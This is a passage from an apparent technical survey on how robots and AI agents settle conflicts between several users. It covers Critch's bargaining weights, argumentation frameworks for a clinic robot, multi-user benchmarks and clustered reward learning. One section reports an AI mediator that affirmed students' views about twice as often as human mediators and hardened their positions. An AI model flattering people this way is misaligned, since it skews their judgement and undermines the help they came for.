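To carry out a bargain, the robot needs weights for Ana and Ben that produce it. If the robot can randomize between plans, the weights that match Nash's solution are inversely proportional to each person's gain over their fallback. With Ben's fallback at 0.45, the best lottery is to choose Fast about 23% of the time and Careful otherwise. Ana then gains 0.283 and Ben gains 0.2125, so Ana's weight is 3/7 and Ben's is 4/7.

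These weights give all three plans a score of 0.5, so the robot cannot use them to choose a plan or decide how to draw the lots. Any other weights select Fast or Careful. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem and suggests adjusting people's rewards very slightly, so that the edge of the region curves and each pair of weights picks out a single point.

Like any weighted sum, the rule also depends on the scale of each person's rewards, so Ana and Ben must agree on a scale before "0.5 each" has a clear meaning. If Ben's rewards were five times as large, the robot would pick Careful even after rain. Nash's solution avoids this, as long as Ben's fallback is on the same scale as his rewards, but it gives more to whoever can more easily do without an agreement.

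Fallbacks also explain why Critch cares so much about Pareto optimality. Suppose Ana could get 0.4 without the robot and Ben could get 0.6. Middle gives Ben too little, and Careful gives Ana too little. A lottery doesn't help, because any lottery that gives Ana 0.4 gives Ben at most 0.575. But if the plan can depend on the rain, Ana expects 0.82 and Ben expects 0.62, so both accept. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch described Pareto optimality as a way to get this agreement, because the better a plan looks to each side, the less likely either is to walk away.

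### Agreements that need someone to be wrong

Ana and Ben both expect to gain from the bet only because they disagree about the chance of rain. Ana prefers the bet to Middle only if she thinks the chance is above one half, and Ben only if he thinks it is below. In the cake example, the bet is wasteful because, whatever the colour, the robot gives one person a whole cake worth 30, when two halves would have been worth 40 in total.

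Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that agreements like these deserve less respect than ordinary trades. When two people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken, which is not so when they swap goods because their tastes differ. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the new plan and there must be a single belief under which all of them would prefer it. The cake bet and the rain bet both fail. A plan to slow down on a wet floor could pass even if Ana and Ben disagreed about how likely the floor was to be wet, provided both would want it at, say, a 50% chance.

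The test would also forbid the deal that rescued the negotiations when the fallbacks were 0.4 and 0.6. That seems right if failure means that Ben carries his own plates, but it is harder to accept if failure means an arms race. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test might also be too narrow for people who cannot put exact probabilities on events.

Pitis makes a related criticism of Desai and colleagues. If the robot knows more than the people it serves, carrying out their bet gives a worse result for the group. A robot that already knew the cake was red would have to give it all to Alice. Pitis would rather use one set of probabilities for everyone, for example by evaluating each person's reward with the robot's own beliefs, so that Harsanyi's theorem would apply again. But Ana and Ben would have to trust those beliefs. If they don't, the resulting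 plan may look worse to them than their fallbacks, and they may never let the robot decide.

Economists had found the underlying conflict long before. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) traces it to work by Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and by Mongin in the 1990s. Suppose a planner must have one reward and one belief, and must choose any option that everyone prefers. If people's beliefs differ, the planner can meet both requirements only by following one person and ignoring the rest. Negotiable reinforcement learning avoids this conflict because its robot has no single belief about the world that is separate from whose reward counts.

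Nakamura shows that the conflict remains even when beliefs are vaguer. In this version, people and the planner may each consider many probabilities, some more plausible than others. The planner must still ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. If Ana's most plausible chance of rain were 0.60 and Ben's 0.61, the planner would have to side with one of them completely. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) links such results to "spurious unanimity", in which people want the same thing for incompatible reasons, as Alice and Bob do.

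### Rewarding good forecasts with control

A policy that covers a longer period can leave one person with almost no influence. Suppose one policy covers ten evenings, Ana and Ben each repeat their own forecast every evening, and it rains on nine of them. Each rainy evening multiplies the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by 3, and the dry one divides it by 7. Ana ends up with about 2,800 times Ben's weight, and his share is about 0.04%. Ben's poor weather forecasts don't justify ignoring his wish for unbroken plates.

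Ben could protect himself by being less certain. If he had allowed a 10% chance from the start that Ana's forecasts were right, he would have given any run of weather at least a tenth of the probability she did. Her odds could then never exceed 10 to 1, and his weight could never fall below 1/11, or about 9%. The person on the frozen lake lost everything in one step because they had allowed no chance that they were wrong. But a weight of 9% would still not make the robot careful, and few people know to hedge this way.

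Critch told Filan that the theorem was partly a negative result and said of the rule, "I don't think that's how you should do things". Critch worried that people would agree to an arrangement that looks excellent according to their own mistaken beliefs and then lose badly. Critch compared it to the stock market, where those who can afford the best predictions gather more and more of the resources. Fairness and cooperation conflict here, and Critch had no theorem for balancing them. By 2020 few researchers had followed up on the work.

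One NIPS reviewer doubted that people would want a Pareto optimal policy, since they often prefer a fair plan to a better one that favours somebody else. Limiting how far the weights can move would be an obvious compromise, but it would rule out some agreements that require a large bet.

### Honest forecasts and shared evidence

The robot also has to find out what people believe, and the rule may not stop them from cheating. Another NIPS reviewer thought it would, because a person gains weight by supplying a model that predicts well. That would be true if people wanted to maximize the expected logarithm of their weight. But Ana wants a fast robot, and weight is useful to her only when it changes the plan.

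Suppose she knows that Ben will report a 0.3 chance of rain. If she honestly reports 0.9, she expects a reward of 0.82. If she pretends to agree with him and reports 0.3, nobody's weight changes, and the robot picks Fast whatever the weather. She then gets 0.9, and Ben gets 0.2 instead of the 0.62 he would have expected from the bet. So people can gain by misreporting a forecast even when it is easy to check afterwards, just as they can gain by exaggerating their tastes. They can also gain by misreporting their fallbacks. If Ben falsely claims that he could get 0.45 on his own, the bargain moves from Middle to Careful and his reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Critch recognizes both problems and leaves them open.

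Even honest people would find the task hard, because the theorem requires a probability for everything the robot might observe. The reviewers doubted that people could state their beliefs so precisely. The theorem also assumes that Ana and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ana says 0.9 because she has seen the rain radar, Ben should treat her forecast as evidence rather than an offer to bet. Critch suggests that she might trade such information for extra weight.

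In theory, honest discussion can resolve much of a disagreement about facts. A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that two people who reason by Bayes' rule from the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a later result by Scott Aaronson, which gives a procedure for two such people to bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, or roughly 100 bits for a gap of 0.1. But people start from different beliefs, and Critch told Filan that the theorem's assumptions are very far from true of them. They may also mean different things by the same words.

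*ARCHES* therefore recommends using moderation to settle as many factual disputes as possible, and keeping the changing weights for those that remain. It warns that a moderator who pushes too hard for agreement could produce groupthink. But if a robot always finds an acceptable plan, people would have less reason to find out who is right. If Ana shows Ben the radar and he moves to 0.9, they have nothing left to bet on. They still have to choose between speed and care, but the weights no longer depend on the rain.

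## Household users who back their preferences with reasons

The methods for several users described so far represent each person's preferences as a set of numbers, without requiring reasons. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025), users give reasons for their preferences, and the robot acts on the option with the strongest case. The method is called a Multi-User Preferences Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework (MUP-QBAF). "Quantitative" means that each argument has a strength, and "bipolar" means that arguments can support as well as attack one another.

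### Options, arguments and strengths

The robot starts with a set of options, such as repeating or not repeating a medical test. Each user favours, opposes or is neutral about each option. Some arguments come from users ("I'm short on time") and others from the robot's observations ("the patient lost their balance"). The options also count as arguments, and they all start with the same strength.

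Every argument has a starting strength τ between 0 and 1. To update it, the robot first calculates

E = (total strength of its supporters) − (total strength of its attackers)

and then

final strength = τ + (1 − τ) · E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive

final strength = τ − τ · E²/(1 + E²) if E is zero or negative

Supporters push the strength towards 1 and attackers push it towards 0. Every chain of links leads to an option and none loops back, so the robot can start with the arguments furthest from the options and work inwards. It then chooses as follows:

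1. It calculates the final strength of every argument.
2. It checks for a conflict, which exists if one user favours an option that another opposes, or if two users favour (or oppose) different options.
3. If there is a conflict, it picks the option with the highest final strength.
4. If there is no conflict, it picks the strongest of the options that someone favours or, failing that, of those that users are neutral about.
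5. If options tie, it uses a fallback that the designer has chosen, such as asking the users for more arguments.

In a conflict, only the arguments count. Someone who opposes an option but gives no reason has no effect on the result.

### One conflict by hand

In the paper's example, a robot guides older patients through frailty tests at a clinic. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver might want to repeat it because the robot sometimes measures badly and patients deserve a second chance, while the patient might not want to because they are short on time. Each reason supports one option and attacks the other, and all reasons and options start with a value of 0.5.

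For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so E²/(1 + E²) is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The strength of repeating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and that of not repeating falls to 0.4. The robot decides to repeat the test.

Then the patient loses their balance. This raises the strength of another argument, that the patient may fall, from 0.5 to 0.6. The risk of falling counts against repeating, so E is now 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the robot changes its decision.

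| Situation | E for repeating | Repeat | Don't repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patient loses balance | 0.5 | **0.600** | 0.400 |
| After the patient loses balance | −0.1 | 0.495 | **0.505** |
| Someone can watch for falls | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last row extends the example by adding an argument from the framework that someone is available to watch for falls. This argument attacks the risk of falling, which brings that risk back to 0.5 and produces a tie, so the robot could ask for more reasons.

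A caregiver who learns that the robot's decision rests on a risk of falling can answer that reason, and the robot can recalculate at once without retraining. If the caregiver were told just the weight on the patient's wishes, 0.505, they could only say that the number is wrong. Answering the robot's reasons is only a possibility so far, because the system does not yet generate explanations or turn what people say into arguments. Users choose the arguments they agree with from a set the researchers wrote in advance.

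### A vote among reasons

When there are only two options, and every direct reason for one is also a reason against the other, the formula always leads the robot to pick the option whose direct reasons have the greater total strength. The number of people who favor each option does not itself affect the choice.

A user can therefore gain by presenting the same case differently. Suppose Ben wants the crockery robot to be careful because the plates are heirlooms, a reason with strength 0.8. Ana wants it to be fast because her guests are hungry, and she adds that they have been travelling all day. If the robot treats the journey as support for the claim that they are hungry, her case has strength 0.6 and Ben wins. If she presents the two as separate reasons, each with strength 0.5, her case has strength 1.0 and she wins.

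Civit and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much each link contributed to a decision. With every argument active, each link directly to an option shifted that option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while each link further back shifted it by about 0.01 or less. They also proved that a new argument for an option widens its lead over the alternatives, except in a few extreme cases. This makes the robot responsive, but it also gives people with more to say an advantage over those who are tired, shy or less fluent. The researchers suggest adding a safety layer to detect manipulation, but have not built one.

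If three flatmates all say that the room is too hot, the robot could count one argument or three. The paper assumes that each user's arguments are distinct and leaves open how to count shared ones.

### What the evaluation covers

The arguments came from design sessions with healthcare professionals and care recipients, and from observing real tests. To evaluate the method, Civit and colleagues calculated the robot's decisions with the arguments switched on and off in every combination and all starting strengths at 0.5, then counted those decisions. They did not compare the method with any other, and no patient or caregiver judged the results.

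| | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient wants to repeat, caregiver doesn't** | | | | |
| All combinations | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Risk of falling active | 120 | 0.0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Arguments about falling removed | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| **Caregiver wants to repeat, patient doesn't** | | | | |
| All combinations | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
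| Risk of falling active | 245,760 | 11.7% | 85.4% | 2.9% |
| Arguments about falling removed | 8,192 | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The risk of falling makes the robot cautious, as the researchers intended. But the percentages are shares of combinations of observations, not shares of patients. Any one of four observations activates the risk, so it is active in 15 of every 16 combinations, even if it is rare in a clinic. Some combinations are also impossible, such as those in which the patient both has and has not reported very poor health.

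In the case where the patient wants to repeat the test, the researchers also varied the starting strength of the fall risk from 0 to 1. The higher the starting strength, the less often the robot repeated the test. Under the formula, the turning point is 0.5. Above that, the patient's single reason can never outweigh the risk once it is active.

### Who sets the strengths

In another of the paper's examples, a caregiver doesn't want to repeat a test because the waiting room is full, and this reason starts with a value of 0.9. The patient wants an accurate result, a reason with a value of 0.7. The robot decides not to repeat the test, by 0.52 to 0.48. After some cancellations, the caregiver lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot decides to repeat it, by 0.505 to 0.495. This caregiver is honest, but one who wanted to go home could have kept the value at 0.9 to avoid repeating the test, just as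 Ben gained by overstating his weight on care.

Someone else could set the strengths, but that person's judgement would then shape every decision. Civit and colleagues consider giving more strength to a caregiver's arguments about health but warn that this could put the caregiver's preferences ahead of the patient's autonomy.

A language model could score the arguments, and the researchers suggest using one to extract arguments from speech. But models favour some values over others. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten vision-language models 8,707 synthetic household scenes in which human values conflict. In one, a robot can mop a slippery hallway or comfort a woman who is crying there. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and they seldom chose the action that protected privacy. When the prompt told them to prioritize a value that conflicted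 with these defaults, they picked the wrong action 80% of the time on average. They were choosing actions, not scoring arguments, but such a model might still give privacy too little weight when a household asks it to take privacy seriously.

Users give up some privacy when they explain their preferences to the household. Someone who wants a quiet evening because of bad medical news must either tell the household about the news or argue with a weaker reason.

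### Voting, taking turns and rank

Simpler rules avoid some of these problems. A vote needs no starting strengths, but it always ties when two people disagree, and in a larger household the same majority can win every time. Taking turns gives fluent people no advantage, but it ignores what is at stake, so the robot would move the heirlooms fast whenever it was Ana's turn. Everyone can also see that a decision was made because it was Ana's turn, but that gives Ben no argument to respond to.

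Ranking the users settles every conflict between people of different rank. Patel and Chernova expect that a robot serving a household with conflicting preferences will have to maintain some hierarchy of control or ownership, but they did not test one. They add that caregivers, doctors and the law may also impose limits, and they call choosing between those limits and the user's wishes an ethical problem.

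Ownership seems the most natural basis for ranking people in a home, and a robot can learn it. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018), a robot estimates the probability that each person owns an object. The probabilities can add up to more than one, because several people may own the same thing. But a couple's plates, sofa and heating usually belong to both of them, and then the robot can't use ownership to decide whose wish should win.

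In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models on requests from simulated office workers, where a senior person's request overrides a conflicting one from a junior. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9 out of 100 for selecting the right requests. When requests conflicted, accuracy in carrying them out fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Yang and colleagues call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decision.

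Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025), in *MAP*, gave a language-model system a different rule for each setting. An office ranked activities, with client meetings first. Housemates discussed the temperature. A care robot served residents in alphabetical order, which is easy to check but would always favour those whose names come earlier in the alphabet. Each setting had 60 preferences and schedule entries and 12 conflicts. A single GPT-4 model found only about half of the entries and, in its worst setting, resolved about 30% of the conflicts. A system that divided the work among several model-based agents did significantly better.

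Twelve people then used the multi-agent system to plan weeks for fictional users. Ten thought resolving conflicts was a good job for AI, because people find it draining. But seven ran into problems such as missed rules or inconsistent decisions, and one complained that the system sometimes favoured them and sometimes their roommate, with no pattern they could plan around. A fixed rule avoids this inconsistency, and so does the argumentation formula, which always gives the same result for the same arguments and strengths.

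A patient's refusal should normally override other people's reasons, even if the patient gives none. In the worked example, the robot's first decision was to repeat a physical test that the patient had declined, because the caregiver had two reasons and the patient had one. A sensible design would apply such vetoes first and weigh reasons only among the remaining options.

### Robots that mediate

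Knowing users' reasons can also help a robot find an option that nobody has proposed. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a resident who is hot and asks a household robot to turn on the living-room air conditioning. Another resident, who is sitting there with a cold, has asked for it to stay off. A good robot explains the problem and offers to cool the first resident's own room. A vote could not produce that answer, and neither could MUP-QBAF, which only chooses among the options it already has.

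*LUDIUS* tests whether AI models can handle such situations, using 750 scored episodes in simulated homes. In negotiation episodes, the robot fails if it simply carries out one side's request. Every model did worst on the episodes about managing several people, where GPT-6 Astra passed 77% (83.5% overall) and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 71% (82.0% overall). Negotiation was among the three weakest of the 15 skills tested. Because the residents are simulated and each episode has one approved outcome, a pass shows that the robot did what the designers thought right, but doesn't show that two real people would accept it.

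A robot can also help people make the decision themselves. *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which a hidden person controlled the robot. In one, a small robot interrupted preschool children's arguments with a distracting noise and then guided the children towards a constructive solution. In the other, a robot intervened in conflicts within student teams, which made the teams more aware of a conflict they might otherwise have suppressed.

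Language models can now do some of this work without a hidden operator. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave people in a dispute an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human novices did. It may also have helped people find agreements that were better for both sides, but that result was only marginally significant.

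Asking people for their reasons can also harden their positions. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests by talking for 8 to 10 minutes with either an AI system or a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose significantly in both groups, and the AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with an average error of 0.61 against the professionals' 0.95. But 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. On a five-point scale, students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues an average of 0.20 points more important than before, while those who talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important.

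Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less and to challenge vague answers. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 16.8%. The students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The results for this version do not include the importance ratings, so it is unclear whether the students also became more flexible. None of the students went on to negotiate with a roommate.

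## Serving many users with a few learned reward functions

A company that sells robots to thousands of people has to settle most of the robots' behaviour before delivery. It could train one reward function for everyone, one for each customer, or something in between. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim and colleagues take the middle option with Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), which sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward function for each group.

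### Why one reward is too few and one each is too many

Suppose ten households each own a crockery robot. Seven owners have Ana's weights and three have Ben's.

| What the company installs | Value to each of the seven | Value to each of the three | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast for everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Middle for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Careful for everyone | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
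| Fast for the seven, Careful for the three | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.87** |

A single reward that maximizes the sum leads to Fast and leaves Ben's group at 0.2. Two rewards give everyone their favourite plan without making anyone worse off, because each robot carries only its own household's plates.

The company will not know these weights, so it has to learn from people's choices, and pooling those choices hides the differences between people. At β = 5, seven of the ten owners almost always choose Fast over Careful, and three almost never do. Pooled, their choices favor Fast 70% of the time, which suggests a mild preference that none of them has.

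In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward must misrepresent a distinctive group by at least some minimum amount, and that this minimum grows as the group's share of the population shrinks. They also trained one reward on preferences from two simulated groups of language-model users. When the groups were the same size, the reward correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

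Learning a separate reward for each person avoids this problem but leaves very little data for each one. If 30 people each label 50 recordings, a reward shared by everyone is trained on 1,500 labels, a reward for each of five equal groups on 300, and a reward for one person on only 50, some of them mistaken. The company also has to check every policy it installs. In the United States, for example, powered exoskeletons for medical use require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every wearer.

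### How PREC forms its groups

Each person watches short recordings of a robot and labels them good or bad. Different people can label different recordings.

PREC begins by ignoring the labels. It pools all the recordings and trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn each state and action into 128 numbers that help predict how the state will change next. Mistaken labels cannot distort this step. PREC then freezes the encoder and gives each group a decoder, a set of three small networks that turn the 128 numbers into a reward. If Rₖ is the average reward per step that group k's decoder gives a recording, then

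P(good | recording, group k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Rₖ))

To find the groups, PREC uses a variant of expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that alternates between guessing who belongs together and fitting a model to each group:

1. For each person and each group, PREC multiplies together the probabilities that the group's decoder gives to the person's labels. It then applies Bayes' rule to get the probability that the person belongs to the group.
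2. It assigns each person to the most probable group.
3. It retrains each decoder. Labels from the group's own members have a weight of 1, and everyone else's have a small weight ν, the "leak", which is 0.05.

Suppose someone labels a fast trip bad and a careful trip good. The first group's decoder gives those labels probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and the second group's decoder gives them 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.72, so if both groups were equally likely at the start, the probability that the person belongs to the second group is 0.92.

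Without the leak, the decoder for a group that briefly has only one or two members could fit their labels too closely, including any mistakes, and PREC could then assign the wrong people to that group in the next round. If PREC has sorted the ten crockery owners correctly and everyone gave the same number of labels, Ben's decoder trains on a total weight of 3 + 7 × 0.05 = 3.35, about 10% of which comes from Ana's group.

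Kim and colleagues prove that the procedure settles down. Let Lᵢₖ be the product from step 1 for person i and group k, and let ρₖ be the starting probability of group k. With K groups, the quantity that PREC improves is

F = Σᵢ [Σₖ qᵢₖ · log(ρₖ · Lᵢₖ) + H(qᵢ)]

Here qᵢₖ is 1/c for the person's own group and ν/c for each of the others, with c = 1 + ν(K − 1). H is the entropy of these shares, which is the same for everyone. Moving a person to their most probable group gives the largest logarithm the largest share, so it cannot lower F. Retraining raises the same weighted sum. Since F also cannot exceed 0, its values must converge.

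The proof requires the starting probabilities ρₖ to stay fixed. It guarantees only that F stops changing, which can happen even with a poor set of groups.

### Tests with scripted users

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots. They used 30 scripted users, each with weights for three features, such as posture, direction and speed. A scripted user labelled a recording good if the recording's weighted score was above 0.5.

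PREC's advantage in sorting these users grew with the number of groups. The researchers measured the sorting with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though the alternative had access to the true features.

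PREC then trained one policy for each group. The researchers compared PREC with a fully pooled reward, fully individual rewards and three published methods that they adapted to this kind of data. One learns a single reward designed to handle inconsistent labels, and the other two adjust a common model to each user. With accurate labels, PREC with three or five groups did best in every task on the mean, the Nash measure and the average for the least satisfied 30%. This largely held when simulated errors altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

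The encoder and the leak mattered much more in some tasks than in others. For the two-legged Walker2d, removing both lowered the average for the least satisfied users from 0.48 to 0.19. For HalfCheetah, it fell only from 0.57 to 0.56. The leak also seems to help only when combined with the encoder. On the one-legged Hopper, a version with only the leak had a lower mean (0.64) than a version with neither (0.68).

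The best approach depends on how many labels each person gives. On Hopper, PREC clearly beat both pooled and individual rewards on overall welfare when people gave 10 to 50 labels. At 500 labels, individual rewards had the highest mean and Nash welfare. For the least satisfied users, the pooled reward was best or close to it when labels were few, but it became much worse between 100 and 500 labels. A company with very little data may therefore be able to start with one pooled reward without harming its least satisfied customers, as long as it replaces that reward as it collects more data.

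The scripted users in these tests suit the method because every script scores recordings by the same three features. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC with real people or physical robots.

### Groups that share the same values but weigh them differently

PREC's decoders are neural networks, so a company can see who is in a group but not easily why. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people largely agree on what a value such as safety means but disagree about how much it matters. Their method learns one reward for each value, which everyone shares, and adds these rewards up with a different set of weights for each group, so the differences between groups can be read from the weights.

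It also trains a single policy network that takes the weights as input, so the same network can serve every group. During training, it collects people's feedback on new behaviour from its current policies, because a reward that fits old recordings may wrongly score what the robot does next.

The researchers tested the method on simulated firefighters, who balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and on a simulated car that balances reaching its destination, safety and comfort. The percentages below show how often a group's reward correctly predicted its members' choices in comparisons held back from the initial training data.

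| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of true weights | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Choices predicted by the new method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Choices predicted without questions about new behaviour | 91.5% | 77.1% |

Four to six groups were enough to predict most choices in the car task, although the simulated people had 14 different sets of weights. But each person had to supply 100 comparisons on every value and another 100 overall before the questions about new behaviour began. That made 400 comparisons per person for the car task, whereas PREC needed only 50 or 100 simpler labels. Two groups with different weights also sometimes ended up with the same policy, so the groups were not always useful.

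*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) applied an earlier version of this approach to real data, the choices of 388 Swiss rail travellers who each picked between two routes nine times. One set of weights matched 80.7% of a person's choices on average, and three sets matched 84.5%, a gain of about one correct choice for every three people.

The three groups of travellers put comfort, time and cost first, respectively. The comfort group had about 262 people, and its weights matched 86.5% of their choices. The time group had about 88 people and a match of 79.7%, and the cost group had about 38 and a match of 81.6%. The two smaller groups were therefore represented less well, even with their own weights.

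### One reward per person, built through conversation

Individual rewards become more practical if each answer carries more information than a label. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tries to get such answers through a conversation. A person names a value, such as respect, and explains whether a few varied examples of behaviour show it. A language model then guesses which features the person is using and suggests others they might consider. The person responds, and may change their mind. Finally, the system picks the example with the most uncertain prediction and requests one more explanation.

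The language model itself serves as the reward function. It takes the whole conversation as input and outputs a judgement of whether new behaviour fits the person's idea of the value.

The researchers ran two studies with 30 people in total. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards behaved respectfully. In the second, 9 people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. They mainly compared their system with a similar one that collected explained examples but left out the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person.

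| Accuracy | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| A network for each person | 59% | **79%** |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

Reflection improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, although the second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 4 to 27). The conversations used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, but took 16 and 18 minutes on average.

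The two studies also show that pooling people's labels works better when people agree more. Participants disagreed more about respect, where they mentioned 12 different features and only one pair used the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels for respect did no better than chance, despite having 21 times as much data as each individual network. People agreed more about the driving dilemmas, and the pooled network did nearly as well as the individual ones. When the input was images, which are harder to learn from, the pooled network did better than the individual ones, with 77% against 67%.

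The system used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so a current model might need fewer examples or judge them better. Several participants changed their idea of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. Even with a better model, accuracy figures would not show whether these participants had discovered what they cared about or adopted the model's suggestions.

### Setting the number of groups

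PREC lets the company choose the number of groups, which it can base on how many policies it is able to check. More groups usually fit people better. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains language models for groups of users, also reports higher rewards with finer groups. A rule based only on fit will therefore tend to keep adding groups.

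Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add a second consideration. They call the share of choices that the groups match "representativeness", and the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree "conciseness". Their method looks for groups that minimize

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

The second term weakly discourages groups that are nearly copies of each other. Conciseness was about 0.05 in both tasks, so it lowered the score by only about 5%.

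In the rail study, the researchers still had to use judgement to choose the number of groups, because their algorithm always used as many as they allowed. Two groups did best on their own score but matched only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than a single group did, so they chose three. Three groups may well be the most useful description of the travellers, but the data did not require that number.

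Averages can also make a missing group look unimportant. Suppose 97 customers are like Ana and three are like Ben. Giving the three their own policy raises the mean only from 0.879 to 0.897, although each of them gains 0.6. PREC's measure for the least satisfied 30% has the same problem, because it averages the three with 27 customers like Ana. It would be 0.83 while Ben's group was still at 0.2.

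### People whom grouping serves badly

Some methods assume that everyone in a group wants exactly the same thing. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) does so, though it acknowledges that real members would differ slightly. The group's reward reflects its typical members, so it fits people worse the further their preferences are from typical.

Small groups have another problem in PREC, because the leak gives each outsider the same weight however many outsiders there are. If 10 of 1,000 users form a group and everyone gives the same number of labels, the outsiders' total weight is 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, against 10 for the members. About 83% of the training weight for the group's reward would then come from outsiders. A company could use a smaller leak, but the tests with 30 users give little guidance on how small it should be.

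Someone who fits no group may be hard to notice. Suppose Dana mainly wants a quiet robot, and neither group's reward reflects that. Her ten labels have a probability of 0.0001 under one decoder and 0.00001 under the other. PREC compares only these two, so it gives her a 91% probability of belonging to the first group. Yet both decoders predict her labels worse than random guessing, which would give them a probability of about 0.001. A company could look for people like Dana by comparing each decoder's probability with that of random guessing before it rescales the decoder probabilities to sum to 1. It could then offer these people an individual reward or start a new group.

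People may also change groups from day to day. In the rail study, business travellers were concentrated in the time group and shoppers in the cost group. A person who travels for work on Monday and shops on Saturday might need both sets of weights. The data included only one kind of trip per traveller, so the study could not test this.

A robot may serve a user poorly even with an accurate model of that user's reward, because some rewards are harder to train a policy on than others. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) proposes starting the training for harder users from policies already trained for easier ones. For example, a robot that can barely walk will struggle to learn to run very fast for one user, but a policy trained for another user who likes a brisk pace gives it a better start. The paper's method, CurriPO, saves every policy it trains. Among the users whom some saved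 policy already serves above a minimum level, it repeatedly picks the worst-served one and continues training from the policy that suits that user best. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that scores highest on their own reward.

In simulations, average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the strongest alternative, and much of the improvement went to users whom ordinary training had served badly. A drawback of the minimum level is that a user whom no saved policy serves well enough has to wait until training for someone else happens to produce one that does.

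Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn several reward functions and a probability for each from comparisons, without assigning people to groups or knowing who made each comparison. This preserves disagreement that a single reward would average away, but the company still has to find out which of the resulting policies suits Dana.

### When the groups share one robot

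All these gains depend on the robot acting differently for different people. If the ten crockery owners live in one building and share a robot that makes a single trip, it can no longer give Fast to the seven and Careful to the three, so it can't reach the mean of 0.87. Knowing both rewards still helps, because the robot can work out how each plan would affect each group, but somebody has to choose a welfare rule. The robot chooses Fast under the sum rule, for a mean of 0.69, and Middle under the worst-off rule, for a mean of 0.50.

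Chakraborty and colleagues apply the worst-off rule to groups in this situation, training one policy to raise the reward of whichever group is currently doing worst. In one test, 80% of simulated users wanted a language model to write positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single pooled reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while the worst-off rule produced reviews that were both positive and short. Those wishes are compatible, but speed and care conflict, so no amount of training will find a plan that both groups like best.

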